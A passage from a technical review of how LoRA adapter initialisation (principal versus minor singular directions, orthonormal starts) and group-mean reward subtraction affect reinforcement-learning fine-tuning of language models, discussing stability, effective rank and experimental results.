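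The comparison with plain LoRA is less clear. LoRA-RLPO beat LoRA by an average of 2.6 points on the small model, but LoRA's average had a standard deviation of 3.0. To test whether perpendicular rows of length one were enough by themselves, the researchers tried two sets unrelated to W, one made of cosine waves and the other of randomly generated wavelets. Both beat LoRA on most of the tests. LoRA-RLMO did about as well as these two, while LoRA-RLPO did better, so only the principal directions seemed to add any benefit beyond that of using perpendicular rows of length one.

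They support the orthonormal start with a theorem about the distance between the weights after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. For small learning rates, their upper bound on this distance is proportional to the largest absolute eigenvalue of I − AᵀA. This number is at least 1 whenever r is smaller than the input width, and perpendicular rows of length one reach that minimum. Any other A also reaches it if no eigenvalue of AᵀA exceeds 2. LoRA's random rows, as the paper defines them, have a length of about one and are nearly perpendicular in 1,536 dimensions, so they would normally reach it too. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why orthonormal rows should do better.

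### Size, direction and the non-zero start

Unlike PiSSA, LoRA-RLPO uses no singular values and starts B at zero. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers also tested OLoRA, which in their version fills both A and B with the principal directions but gives every direction length one. Its reward collapsed later and less severely than PiSSA's, so large singular values explain only part of PiSSA's collapse. The rest may come from fixing the output directions as well as the input directions, or from the larger steps possible when both factors start away from zero.

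For the minor directions, removing the singular values made training almost as stable as LoRA. The researchers take this as evidence that singular values destabilize MiLoRA too. However, removing them changes the size of the factors surprisingly little. A product of size 5.11 with 16 components has a root-mean-square singular value of about 1.3, so setting every singular value to one shortens the average factor by only about 12 percent. The cause may be a few layers with larger minor singular values, or MiLoRA may already have been close to instability.

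When the learning rate was reduced during training, MiLoRA's reward curve became similar to LoRA's, although its final score on the small model was still 10.7 points lower. PiSSA still collapsed late in training. Both runs started at 1e-5, so they don't show whether a lower rate from the beginning would have prevented the collapse on this model.

### How rewards change the adapter's own directions

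Liu and colleagues asked which part of reinforcement learning makes adapters behave differently. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models in four ways, each closer to reinforcement learning than the last. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second replaced the example answers with correct answers written by the model itself. The third also kept the model's wrong answers and subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward, so if two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. The fourth was GRPO, which also samples new answers during training and limits each step.

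They measured how evenly an update is spread over its own singular components. If pᵢ is component i's share of the sum of squared singular values, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equal components give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90 and 10 percent give 1.38.

Under GRPO, the effective rank of the update fell during training at every learning rate from 5e-6 to 5e-3, so the update became concentrated in fewer directions. Under supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank rose after about 25 steps at the middle rates of 5e-5 and 5e-4, which were also the best rates for the models that benefited from supervised fine-tuning. At small learning rates, the directions of the update turned faster under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning.

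Training on the model's own correct answers gave much the same pattern as training on examples. Only subtracting the group's mean reward changed the pattern, and that was enough to make it resemble GRPO's. This complicates the account in *The Path Not Taken*, which starts from the limited change in the model's outputs. For these two measures, at least, subtracting the mean mattered more than sampling new answers or limiting the steps.

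This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning preserves the leading directions of W, because an update's own directions can change quickly while the update remains too small to change those of the much larger matrix it is added to. Liu and colleagues measured the adapter's own directions and didn't compare PiSSA with MiLoRA, so their results can't show whether W's largest or smallest singular components are the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

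They do suggest why subtracting the mean might matter. Answers to the same question have much in common, and the subtraction cancels much of what they share while preserving their differences. In a simplified model with two answers, ρ is the correlation between the answers along directions the pretrained model already uses, and κ is their correlation along newly useful directions. The subtraction keeps a fraction (1 − ρ²)/2 of the part of the squared error that involves only the old directions, and (1 − ρκ)/2 of the part that combines old and new ones. With ρ = 0.8 and κ = −0.5, these fractions are 0.18 and 0.70.

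Training therefore responds relatively less to the old directions. This resembles off-principal learning, but it follows from assuming that answers agree along the old directions and differ along the new ones. The model also implies that a lower learning rate is better when the mean is subtracted, which fits the experiments in which PiSSA and MiLoRA worked at 1e-6 and failed at 1e-5.

Based on these results, Liu and colleagues designed a training rule for reinforcement learning. It takes the part of each update to B that lies outside B's current output directions and spreads it more evenly. The rule had the highest accuracy in six of eight combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2-3B scored 47.7 percent with it and 42.4 percent with ordinary Adam, with standard errors of 1.9 and 3.3 points. If turning towards new output directions helps, an adapter's initial directions may matter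 less than whether training can move it away from them.

Input and output directions may also play different roles. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared rank-1 LoRA adapters with the largest component of the update from full reinforcement learning. The adapters matched its output direction more closely than its input direction. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts which outputs the model favours, while the changes on the input side are too complex for a simple low-rank matrix to capture.

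But LoRA's starting values could also produce this asymmetry. B starts at zero and takes its first direction from the gradient, while A starts with random directions that training has to turn it away from. When Liu and colleagues instead started A at zero and B with random values, the side that turned more during training also switched. LoRA-RLPO and LoRA-RLMO set only the starting input directions, so their similar scores don't show whether the choice between principal and minor output directions would make a larger difference.
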